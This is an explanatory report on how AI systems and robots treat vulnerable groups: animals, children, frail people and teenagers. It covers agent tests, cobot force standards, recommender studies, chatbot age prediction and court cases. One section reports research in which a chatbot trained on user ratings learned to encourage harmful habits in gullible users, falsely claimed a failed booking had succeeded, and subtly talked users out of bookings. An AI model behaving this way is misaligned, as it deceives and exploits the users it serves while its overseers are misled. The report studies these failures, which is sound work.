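A model can recognise prejudice against animals without judging it morally wrong. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as mattering less because of their species, more than half of them about animals that people eat. The models had to decide whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. According to the summary by Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), the models recognised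 speciesist statements but rarely condemned them.

### What agents do

The bullfight paper tests what models do when they can buy tickets for a customer. A customer asks for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for instance, and never mentions animals. The agent chooses from six to eight options, at least one of which involves exploiting animals. The researchers wrote that option to match the request most closely. They used 13 such scenarios and varied the price, rating and order of the options to check that these did not determine the choice.

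None of the ten models avoided the harmful options more often than an agent picking at random, which would avoid them 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each avoided them 19% of the time.

Comparing these scores with chance makes the models look worse than they are. A travel agent who followed the request without thinking about animals would book the bullfight nearly every time, so a score of 19% may reflect obedience more than indifference. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and want to find out what human travel agents would book. In a more telling test, they changed the agent's instructions to say that it worked for a company whose brand values included being good to animals. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points even though the instructions did not name any activity to avoid, which shows that the models mostly had the knowledge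 they needed but had not been using it.

The agents' choices also varied widely between activities. Averaged across models, agents avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. This link is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios, but it would make sense if the models had learned more about which activities people object to than about which ones hurt animals.

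*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates detecting an animal from valuing it. Language models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When something blocks the way, the software stops the tractor and identifies the obstacle for the model, for example as a pig. The model can drive over the animal without penalty or go around it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel out of about 200. A tractor that hits a rock loses 10 units and is dented. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and could act to avoid a penalty.

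The researchers ran the game with two sets of instructions. One said the crew would be scored on its crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out. Neither mentioned harm to animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model chose to drive over the animal.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
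| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Saving fuel does not explain why models drove over animals. Terra spared nearly every animal and still harvested the most corn. About a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, and some models drove over animals even then.

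Hay bales were a check on whether models were protecting animals or just being careful. Terra flattened 70% of the bales, so it was treating animals differently from objects. Sol avoided almost all the bales too, and its messages show that it was trying not to damage them. Concern for property may also help explain why all nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs.

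No real pig was in danger in this test. The instructions told the models to act as though the shift were real, but some called it a game in their reasoning, and DeepSeek once gave this as a reason why killing an animal was acceptable. A model might therefore behave better with a real tractor. It might also behave worse, because the test listed morality as one of three goals and few operating manuals for farm machinery do.

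The second possibility is more worrying because the moral instruction was easy to weaken. The standard instructions included four points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. When the researchers removed them, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect. With the four points in place, Gemini tended to reason like a driver following the machine's rules. Turning off step-by-step reasoning weakened the moral instruction even more, raising Haiku's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%.

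Models' scores for talk and action also do not match well. Haiku had the lowest ANIMA score of the four models above, but spared more than 95% of the animals in front of its tractor when morality counted. Among the four models that took both agent tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different things, because the travel test requires the agent to notice a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the tractor test requires it to give something up to avoid a harm that is spelled out.

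For the tractors, at least, the most effective fix was to include the treatment of animals in the crew's score. With this change, Sonnet 5 and Haiku each drove over fewer than one in a hundred animals. A later section discusses how much an animal should count.

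## What do robots that work close to people assume about their bodies?

Robots that share a workspace with people will sometimes touch them, so engineers must decide how hard a touch is acceptable. They use tables of permitted force and pressure for each part of the body to calculate a maximum speed for the robot. The robot then moves as though everyone near it had the kind of body the tables were based on.

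### From a pain threshold to a speed

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is usually an arm that works beside people without a fence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set rules for these arms in *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066. One of its four methods, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person if the contact stays within set limits. The limits are meant to ensure that accidental contact causes at most the onset of pain and no injury, not even a slight one.

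In DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), Germany's accident insurers describe how to check an arm. The tester lets it hit or squeeze a fixed measuring device that contains a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the body. Compressing the spring by one millimetre takes 10 newtons for the abdomen, 25 for the chest, 75 for the face or hand and 150 for the forehead. (A small apple weighs about one newton.)

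The arm must stay within limits on both pressure and force. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, which concentrate a small force on a small area. The force limit is also needed because a padded arm may put little pressure on the skin but still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. Engineers treat clamping separately from bumps because a trapped hand can't move away from the load as a bumped shoulder can. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explained that people can tolerate much more force from a bump than from a squeeze.

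To convert a force into a speed, engineers need the robot's effective mass, which is the mass a person would feel behind the point of contact. It differs from the weight of the whole arm because some parts of the arm move slowly or not at all. Suppose that all the energy of the moving mass $m$ goes into compressing a body part of stiffness $k$. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\text{and so}\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{m k}}$$

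Take a permitted force of 280 newtons for a brief bump to the chest, and an effective mass of 16.5 kilograms. The chest's stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre is 25,000 newtons per metre, which gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{16.5 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.44 \text{ metres per second}$$

This is about a third of walking pace. An arm with an effective mass of 6.5 kilograms could move at 0.69 metres per second. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) used these two masses in experiments because they are roughly in the range of real cobots. The paper calls the spring model a considerable simplification, since real tissue does not behave like a simple spring, but reports that the model estimates peak force well.

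The calculation also depends on which part of the body the arm hits. An arm 1.25 metres above the floor would hit most standing adults in the chest, but it would hit a child 1.35 metres tall, and many adults in wheelchairs, at about eye level. The face is three times as stiff as the chest, so by the same formula the force would be about 1.7 times as great, though the difference is smaller if the head is free to move back. DGUV tells designers to keep the arm's path away from the head, and never to let the eyes or larynx be a point of contact. A designer who follows this advice but considers only standing adults could still put the arm's path at a child's eye level.

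A child is also lighter than an adult. If a robot arm with an effective mass of 16.5 kilograms hits someone and stays in contact, a 20-kilogram child moves off about two and a half times as fast as a 75-kilogram adult. The child may feel less force at first because she moves more easily, but she is more likely to fall.

### Whose pain set the limits?

The limits for clamping pressure in ISO/TS 15066 came from a University of Mainz study that tested 100 people at 29 points on the body. Researchers pressed a small, blunt-edged plunger against each person until it began to hurt slightly. The catalogue entry for *Pressure pain thresholds*, by Geissler, Letzel and colleagues, describes the participants as healthy volunteers. Its age terms range from "adolescent" to "aged" but do not include "child".

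The limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. Behrens and colleagues report that ISO's experts estimated them from published literature and regarded them as preliminary. The researchers therefore tested 112 people, swinging a padded or hard-faced pendulum at them a little faster each time until it hurt. Doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there could affect vital nerves. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so the researchers built a statistical model that can set limits for a mixed group of workers.

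The limits do not rule out pain, even for healthy adults. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, ISO/TS 15066 treats the third quartile of the measured pain-onset thresholds as a suitable limit. At that level, three quarters of the people tested have already begun to feel pain. In the paper's own tests, pain began below the ISO limits. But very few volunteers had even a minor bruise after going on to the most pain they could bear, so the limits probably leave people like them a reasonable margin before injury.

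*The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the force needed to start an injury at roughly three times the force that causes slight pain at the skin. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in a frail person. Older people feel pressure pain at lower forces, as Lucas and colleagues note, so contact at a limit based on younger adults will hurt more of them. Their bones may also break more easily, which a pain test cannot measure. Someone with no feeling in her legs would never report pain there, but a robot could injure her as easily as anyone else.

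Lucas and colleagues want to build a crash-test dummy that responds to pain as people do. They tested 11 men aged 23 to 58, after screening out applicants with illnesses or past injuries. The funder had asked for men only, to exclude differences between the sexes. A medium-sized plunger applied near the elbow began to cause pain at 64 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 45. If thresholds vary this much among 11 healthy men, an average for all adults would be a poor guide to any one person. The researchers acknowledge that the dummy would represent only the group they studied.

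The missing data on children would be hard to collect, because an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an experiment that hits children until they feel pain. Behrens and colleagues also reject data from cadavers and animals, since those studies mostly used forces large enough to kill. Engineers could learn something from records of childhood injuries. But where children are likely to be present, it seems better to make the robot light, slow and padded, or to stop it before it can touch anyone, than to rely on a pain threshold.

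### Numbers for factories, but not for homes

ISO has since moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into its main standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), also known as ISO 10218-2. The standard applies to workplaces that keep the public out, where the people allowed near the robot are "working adults". According to ISO's page for the standard, its exclusions include consumer products, service robots, aids for physically impaired people and the hazards that arise when the public has access.

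Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers robots that fetch things, carry people or help them move, for users "irrespective of age or capability". But ISO warned that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision existed yet. In a note, it promised that a future edition would include fuller figures for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women, but the introduction says only that it "might".

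| Standard | People expected near the robot | Limits on contact |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 (2016) | Industrial workers | Force and pressure for 29 points on the body |
| ISO 10218-2 (2025) | Working adults | In an annex that is guidance, not a requirement |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Users of any age or capability | No agreed figures for collisions |
| ISO 13482, draft revision | People at home, at work and in public places | No annex of contact limits in the 2024 draft |

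Engineers have detailed figures for healthy adults in factories, but not for the children and frail people who may live with a robot. It was reasonable to leave children out of a standard for places they cannot enter. But a café or school may buy the same robot arm that factories use, and it is a problem if the arm's makers or owners treat the factory limits as safe for everybody.

The 2014 standard does require manufacturers to consider differences in users' and bystanders' physical condition, and the chance that a person or pet will jump in front of the robot. ISO includes domestic animals among the "safety-related objects" to protect from harm, although which animals count depends on the robot's intended use. A manufacturer that met these requirements would still have to choose its own limit for how hard a robot may bump a three-year-old.

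ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally, and the draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the approval phase. The contents list that ISO circulated with the 2024 version includes clauses on collisions and physical contact, and annexes on matters such as braking distance and boarding lifts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objected that the proposed revision sets no limits and offers no test methods.

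In 2016, ISO accepted preliminary estimates for factory workers and said that it expected to revise them. It could do the same for children, starting with deliberately low limits. The argument against this is that a number without good evidence could give false confidence, and that a manufacturer can assess the risks in a nursing home better than a committee can. But without published limits, each manufacturer has to guess, and parents have no common figure for comparing two robots.

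Another ISO committee has drafted contact limits for machinery in general. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025) covers the body only up to the shoulders, and ISO referred it back to the committee. Even if ISO publishes it, it will be of limited help with toddlers, whose heads are level with many machines. (A later section covers the law on machinery.)

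### The toddler and the security robot

In July 2016, a security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The robot, a Knightscope K5, was about five feet tall and 300 pounds (136 kilograms). It patrolled the centre and alerted the authorities to unusual events.

The boy's family and the company, Knightscope, gave conflicting accounts. Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, reported that one of the boy's parents said the robot hit his head and he fell face down. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, Knightscope said its robot's video showed the child running towards the robot, which veered away and stopped. According to the company, the boy then looked back at his parents, ran into the robot and fell.

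The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) repeats an allegation that could help decide between the accounts, that the robot ran over the boy's foot. If the allegation is right, the robot either had not stopped or had started again while he was beside it. Starting again would be a different fault from failing to stop, because the robot would have lost track of a child who was too close and too low for some of its sensors. The K5 had nearly 30 sensors and a range of more than 300 feet, but range does not help a robot detect a child lying against its base.

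Even on Knightscope's account, stopping did not make the robot harmless, and the same was true of the sidewalk robot in West Hollywood. The force of the first impact depends on the relative speed of the two bodies, so a toddler who runs into a parked robot at 1.5 metres per second hits it as hard as if it had rolled into him at that speed while he stood still. Stopping does prevent the robot from then running him over. The robot also needs padding at the height of a toddler's head to soften the first impact, and it has to stop far enough away for a parent to catch him before he hits it.

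The shopping centre took its robots out of service while it investigated, according to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016). Knightscope apologised and called the collision a "freak accident". But toddlers often run while looking the other way, so a company that puts a 300-pound robot in a shopping centre should expect collisions like this one.

### The chess robot that closed on a finger

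It is clearer how a robot injured a child in Moscow six years later, because a video shows it. A robot arm was playing chess against a seven-year-old boy at the Moscow Open. It removed one of his pieces from the board, and he quickly put another on the same square. The arm reached for that piece and gripped his finger instead, according to The Washington Times (2022). AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that four adults struggled to free him. Freeing him took about 15 seconds, and his finger was broken.

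Sergey Smagin, vice-president of Russia's chess federation, said the boy had apparently broken a safety rule by not waiting for the robot to finish its move, International Business Times reported. The robot had appeared at many earlier events without an incident, so most players evidently waited. But a rule that works only if people follow it is poor protection for an excited child. The arm behaved as though anything on that square must be a chess piece. Its designers could, for example, have added a sensor that stopped the arm whenever anything crossed the edge of the board, without teaching it to recognise fingers.

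They could also have made the gripper too weak to break a finger without affecting the game, because picking up a chess piece takes very little force. For industrial arms, DGUV already tells designers to expect people to reach in by reflex, and to give anyone who gets trapped a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A child playing alone might not know about the switch or be able to reach it, so a gripper that opens by itself when it meets unexpected resistance would be safer.

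### Robots that take instructions from a language model

Force limits cannot prevent every harm a robot might do. A home robot told to clear the hallway might put an old woman's walking frame in a cupboard. The robot has not touched her, but she can no longer get to the bathroom safely. The same action would be harmless if the frame were a spare. A robot that uses a language model to interpret instructions relies on that model to tell the two cases apart.

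*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing for this kind of problem before such robots enter people's homes. Some of its tests examine whether a model judges an instruction's safety in context. Others look for direct discrimination, or treating people differently because of who they are. The tasks include deciding how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and whom to help at home. In earlier work, Hundt and other researchers found that an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races.

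These tests use established methods for connecting language models to robots, but they measure the model's answers rather than a physical robot's movements. They can reveal a bad decision without endangering anyone, though not whether the robot could carry it out or whether a separate safety system would stop it. The evidence from Palo Alto and Moscow comes from physical robots.

A robot can treat a disabled person differently without treating them worse. It should probably leave a wheelchair user more room than someone on foot, because the chair needs space to turn, but it has no such reason to look afraid of them. A test that only counts differences would class both as discrimination, so the tester also has to judge whether each difference helps the person.

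A force limit could stop a robot from shoving the woman in the hallway, whatever its language model output, but not from taking her frame, because the gripper touches only the frame. To leave the frame where it is, the robot needs a world model that includes whose it is and what she cannot do without it.

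## How do recommenders and chatbots misjudge vulnerable users?

Recommenders and chatbots have no physical contact with users, so their worst mistakes are about a user's tastes, age and state of mind. A recommender has to infer these from what she clicks and how long she watches. A chatbot also has what she writes, but this helps only if the system is built to act on it.

### How a feed gets its order

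When someone opens a video app, the recommender picks some candidate videos, predicts how she will respond to each and puts the highest scores first. In simplified form,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(k \mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the video, and $k$ is a kind of engagement, such as watching to the end or sharing. $P$ is the predicted probability of that engagement, and $w_k$ is how much the company values it. The formula has no term for whether the video is good for the user unless the company adds one.

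A recommender's predictions about a user come largely from other people's behavior. *An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation* (2024) describes a classroom app that ranks pictures partly by what similar users engaged with. Children who use it learn that a recommender does not need to analyze what the pictures show if it has data from enough users.

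A recommender can let a majority's tastes crowd out a minority's. Suppose 3% of a service's users are children, and a cartoon appeals to 60% of the children and 10% of the adults. If a new user watches it, the chance that this user is a child is only about 16%, because adults are so numerous. Now suppose 80% of children and 5% of adults would watch a second cartoon, while 5% of children and 40% of adults would watch a thriller. The recommender predicts a 17% chance that the user will watch the second cartoon and a 35% chance for the thriller, so it puts the thriller first.

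If the user finds and watches another cartoon with the same appeal as the first, the chance that she is a child rises to about 53% and the second cartoon now ranks above the thriller. Personalisation can therefore overcome the majority's influence on the ranking, but only with enough viewing history, so a child who has watched little gets the adults' ranking.

*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, found that ambiguous search terms brought up more Russian recommendations than Kyrgyz ones, with an odds ratio of 4.81. Sharing a device can hide a child from a recommender by mixing her viewing history with an adult's, but in this audit some children who shared got more recommendations in their family's language. When the adult watched Kyrgyz videos, these children got more Kyrgyz recommendations than children with their own device, even if the children who shared watched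 Russian videos.

### Children in recommender data

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, tested whether the majority's influence on recommenders makes children's recommendations worse. In their data from a music service, listeners aged 12 to 16 accounted for 7% of plays. They trained four simple recommenders on three months of listening by 18,065 people, including 1,215 children, and compared each person's top 50 suggestions with what that person played in a later month.

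The children did not get worse recommendations than the adults. One of the two personalised methods, iALS, gave children clearly better ones, scoring 0.027 for them and 0.019 for listeners aged 17 to 29. The researchers think this is because children tend to like songs that are popular with everyone, and recommenders favour popular songs.

Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, then repeated the experiment with films, books and a different set of music records. The table gives the results for iALS. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the recommender puts things the person chose near the top of the list. Scores are comparable only within a row.

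| Domain | Main adult group | Children | Children, when trained only on children's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.197 |
| Music | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Books | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.034 |

Children got somewhat worse film recommendations than adults and better music recommendations. Their book recommendations also scored higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The genres of the recommended books matched children's past reading less closely than they matched adults', a statistically significant difference. The recommender had less data on the children, who had recorded an average of 4.5 books each, compared with about 12 for the main adult group.

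The adult majority in the training data seems to have a real but modest effect on children's recommendations, and it does most harm where children's tastes differ from what is popular. Removing the adults made the recommendations for children worse in all three domains, probably in part because it left so little data. The film recommender, for example, had only 218 children to learn from. Adults' choices are evidently very useful for predicting children's.

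These results provide little evidence about young children because the music and book data left out everyone under 12. Children's tastes also change quickly. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogin and Pera, 2025) points out that simulations of recommenders usually assume that preferences are stable, which may not be true of a child who is still developing.

A bigger limitation is that the score measures how well a recommender predicts what a child will choose. A recommender could get a perfect score while showing a thirteen-year-old one crash diet after another.

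### What teenagers with body worries see

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Meta's researchers then sampled the posts these teenagers saw over three months.

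Duan (段), who summarised the Reuters story in Chinese, reports that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. The category included posts that prominently displayed or judged people's bodies, and posts about disordered eating. Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behavior, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the first group saw, nearly twice the share for their peers. Instagram's rules did not ban the eating disorder adjacent posts, though Meta's advisers had recommended limiting much of this material.

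The study shows a correlation, which has at least three possible explanations. The posts may have made the teenagers feel worse. Teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts, or looked at them for longer. Or something else, such as bullying at school, may have caused both. The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* reports that Meta's researchers stressed they had not shown that Instagram caused the feelings.

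It is tempting to ask how much of the gap came from the teenagers and how much from the algorithm, but the two can multiply each other. Suppose body-related posts start at 3.3% of everyone's feed and one girl looks at each of them 20% longer than at other posts. Suppose also that every time the recommender updates, it raises the odds of showing her such a post by the same 20%. After $n$ updates, their share $s_n$ of her feed satisfies

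$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = 1.2^n \times \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

After seven updates, the share is 10.9%, slightly more than Meta found among the unhappy teenagers. Real recommenders are more complicated and don't let one topic grow forever. But in this example the gap would vanish if either the girl looked at every post for the same time or the recommender ignored how long she looked, so it makes little sense to assign, say, 60% of the gap to her and 40% to the algorithm.

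Researchers can isolate a recommendation algorithm's effect on a feed by using automated accounts, which have no moods or tastes. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) compared new automated profiles that watched only well-known children's channels with profiles that watched random videos, and collected 5.7 million recommendations in all. The children's profiles quickly began to get more children's videos, and only the recommender's response to their viewing could explain the difference. The experiment shows that feeds adapt quickly, but it cannot show whether a real teenager would keep watching.

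Studies of political content are more reassuring about recommenders. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study that found YouTube did not steer users towards radical content. When people with strong political views began watching moderate videos, the recommendations became more moderate after about 30 videos. Another study found that people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to limit the range of political news they saw. More evidence is needed before applying these findings to eating disorders. If a recommender takes about 30 videos to adjust, someone who is ill would have to ignore dieting videos about 30 times in a row, which may be very hard.

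TikTok also gives its users less control than older platforms do. As *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* explains, people on most social media shape what they see by choosing accounts to follow, while TikTok's main feed depends heavily on how they engage with each video. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced disordered eating and seen a lot of content about it on TikTok. Such interviews can describe the experience but can't show how common it is or what caused it. The researchers also note that TikTok can make people with eating disorders feel less alone, so hiding every video on the subject to protect them could hurt some of them.

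A recommender that relies on who watches what may treat recovery videos and videos that encourage eating disorders as similar if the same people watch both. A patient looking for help could get more of what she is trying to avoid, even though the recommender correctly identified the topic she is interested in. *Blurring the Boundaries* examines how the two kinds of video overlap in the feeds of people with eating disorders.

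An experiment could settle much of this. A platform could pick half of the affected teenagers at random, stop using the time they spend on body-related posts to choose what they see, and check after a few months whether they felt better than the other half. Only the platforms can run that test at scale.

### The cases in court

Two juries have ruled against social media companies without such an experiment. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)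 reports that Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one. The company argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

The Los Angeles verdict is weak evidence about ranking. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The jury also had to decide about one person rather than estimate an average effect on teenagers.

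A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer-protection claims against Meta. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, explains that the jury is only advisory and the judge makes the final ruling, with a verdict expected in October. The trial also covers claims by all 29 states that Meta collected children's data illegally. According to the Associated Press headline *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026), the states accuse Meta of exploiting young people's vulnerability, which is a more serious charge than failing to notice it.

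### When the system is right about who is vulnerable

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a chatbot can learn to exploit vulnerable users without anyone intending it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played users who talked to it and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

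In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a harmful habit they wanted to continue, such as drug use. Some users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get a good rating from them through harmful behavior, in this case by encouraging the habit. When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned to do this within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users gameable. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. The trained chatbot encouraged the gameable users' harmful habits and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target the gameable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

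Training for a good average tends to neglect a small group when improving results for that group would take effort away from the majority. Here, though, the chatbot could get higher ratings from the 2% while barely lowering its ratings from the other 98%, if it could tell the two groups apart.

Say that encouraging a bad habit earns one extra point from a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. A chatbot that can't tell users apart would lose 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging everybody:

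$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96$$

A chatbot that is bad at recognising gameable users would learn to give everyone good advice. One that recognises them perfectly gains 0.02 points per conversation by encouraging only them, so with this objective, vulnerable users are safer if the chatbot is bad at recognising them.

One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was to mix standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

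The other remedy was to have a second language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, though in one setting it led to subtler manipulation. Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool failed. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that it had made the booking, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

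Ordinary spot checks could easily miss behavior that affects 2% of users. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two gameable users, with a 13% chance of including none. Even a developer who found one bad answer might take it for a stray error, unless the check also compared how the chatbot treated different kinds of users.

These experiments used small models and simulated users. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and real people may leave fainter clues about their weaknesses than the written descriptions did. The experiments don't show how often deployed chatbots do this. But a small minority of users who reward harmful answers would be enough to cause it in a real service, and it seems very likely that any popular chatbot has some.

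### Guessing a user's age

Companies try harder to detect age than any other vulnerability, because many protections depend on it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics discussed, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI moves accounts that seem to belong to minors into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth. An adult can reverse this by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

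*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported the launch of a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. This version rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. According to OpenAI, it also reduces content such as graphic violence and unhealthy dieting.

OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a Decoder article drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would give 12 million minors the adult version. How much this harms them depends on what that version allows. OpenAI had planned to allow erotic chats for adults, which its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed. In March 2026, the company postponed the plan indefinitely.

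TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been wrongly put in teen mode and see the checks needed to get out as an invasion of privacy. Even a low error rate for adults would affect many people. If we assume, with invented figures, that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and misclassifies 5% of them, 45 million adults would be in teen mode alongside the 88 million minors it caught, or about a third of the accounts there. OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring less evidence before it moves an account to teen mode, but it would then move more adults too.

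Being mistaken for a minor is a nuisance for most adults. It is worse for those who have neither an identity document nor a face that the software accepts as adult. An adult with a learning disability might also be more likely to be mistaken for a minor if she asks about the same topics as schoolchildren, and she would then have to prove her age to be treated like other adults. A wrongly restricted adult can usually appeal, but a child who is mistaken for an adult has little reason to report the error and may not know about it.

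Age is also only a rough guide to vulnerability. A 19-year-old with an eating disorder may need limits on dieting content more than a healthy 17-year-old does, but a system that applies those limits only to minors would not protect the 19-year-old, even if it predicted age perfectly.

### Knowing that a user is thirteen

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, with clues that the user was a child, such as mentions of middle-school homework and the start of puberty. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to teen mode. When the testers then repeatedly wrote that they were 13, the chatbot replied with a remark about how people develop "at 13" but still did not switch them from the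 adult version.

So the language model had registered the user's age, but the part of the service that decides on protections had not acted on it. The testers' accounts may have differed from a real child's in other signals, such as times of use, and a longer test might have ended differently. Still, it seems that a user who plainly states their age several times should at least get the teen protections until someone checks.

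The group also tested accounts registered to teenagers before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often told users to talk to a trusted adult. But on prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks, so the teen version may not have caused the declines.

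New accounts linked to a parent sent no alerts, even after testers discussed self-harm for up to an hour. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but Fowler says the group also saw failures well after that. These accounts were already in teen mode, so a better age predictor would not have helped.

A company that correctly infers that a user is thirteen and unhappy about her body could show her fewer dieting videos, or use the same inference to keep her watching. If unhappy users watch dieting videos for longer, a recommender that optimizes only for engagement will show her more of them, and more accurate predictions will make it better at holding her attention. The simulated tractors spared more animals once their instructions included a reason to do so. Similarly, recognizing this girl's vulnerability more accurately protects her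 only if the system's objective gives weight to her welfare.

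## How much testing would show that a rare group is safe?

A short record without injuries is weak evidence of safety. A robotaxi that injured one in every 200 wheelchair users it encountered would have about a 60% chance of passing 100 of them without injuring anyone. A developer needs many more encounters to rule out a harm rate like that. The number can be calculated with a simple statistical rule called the rule of three.

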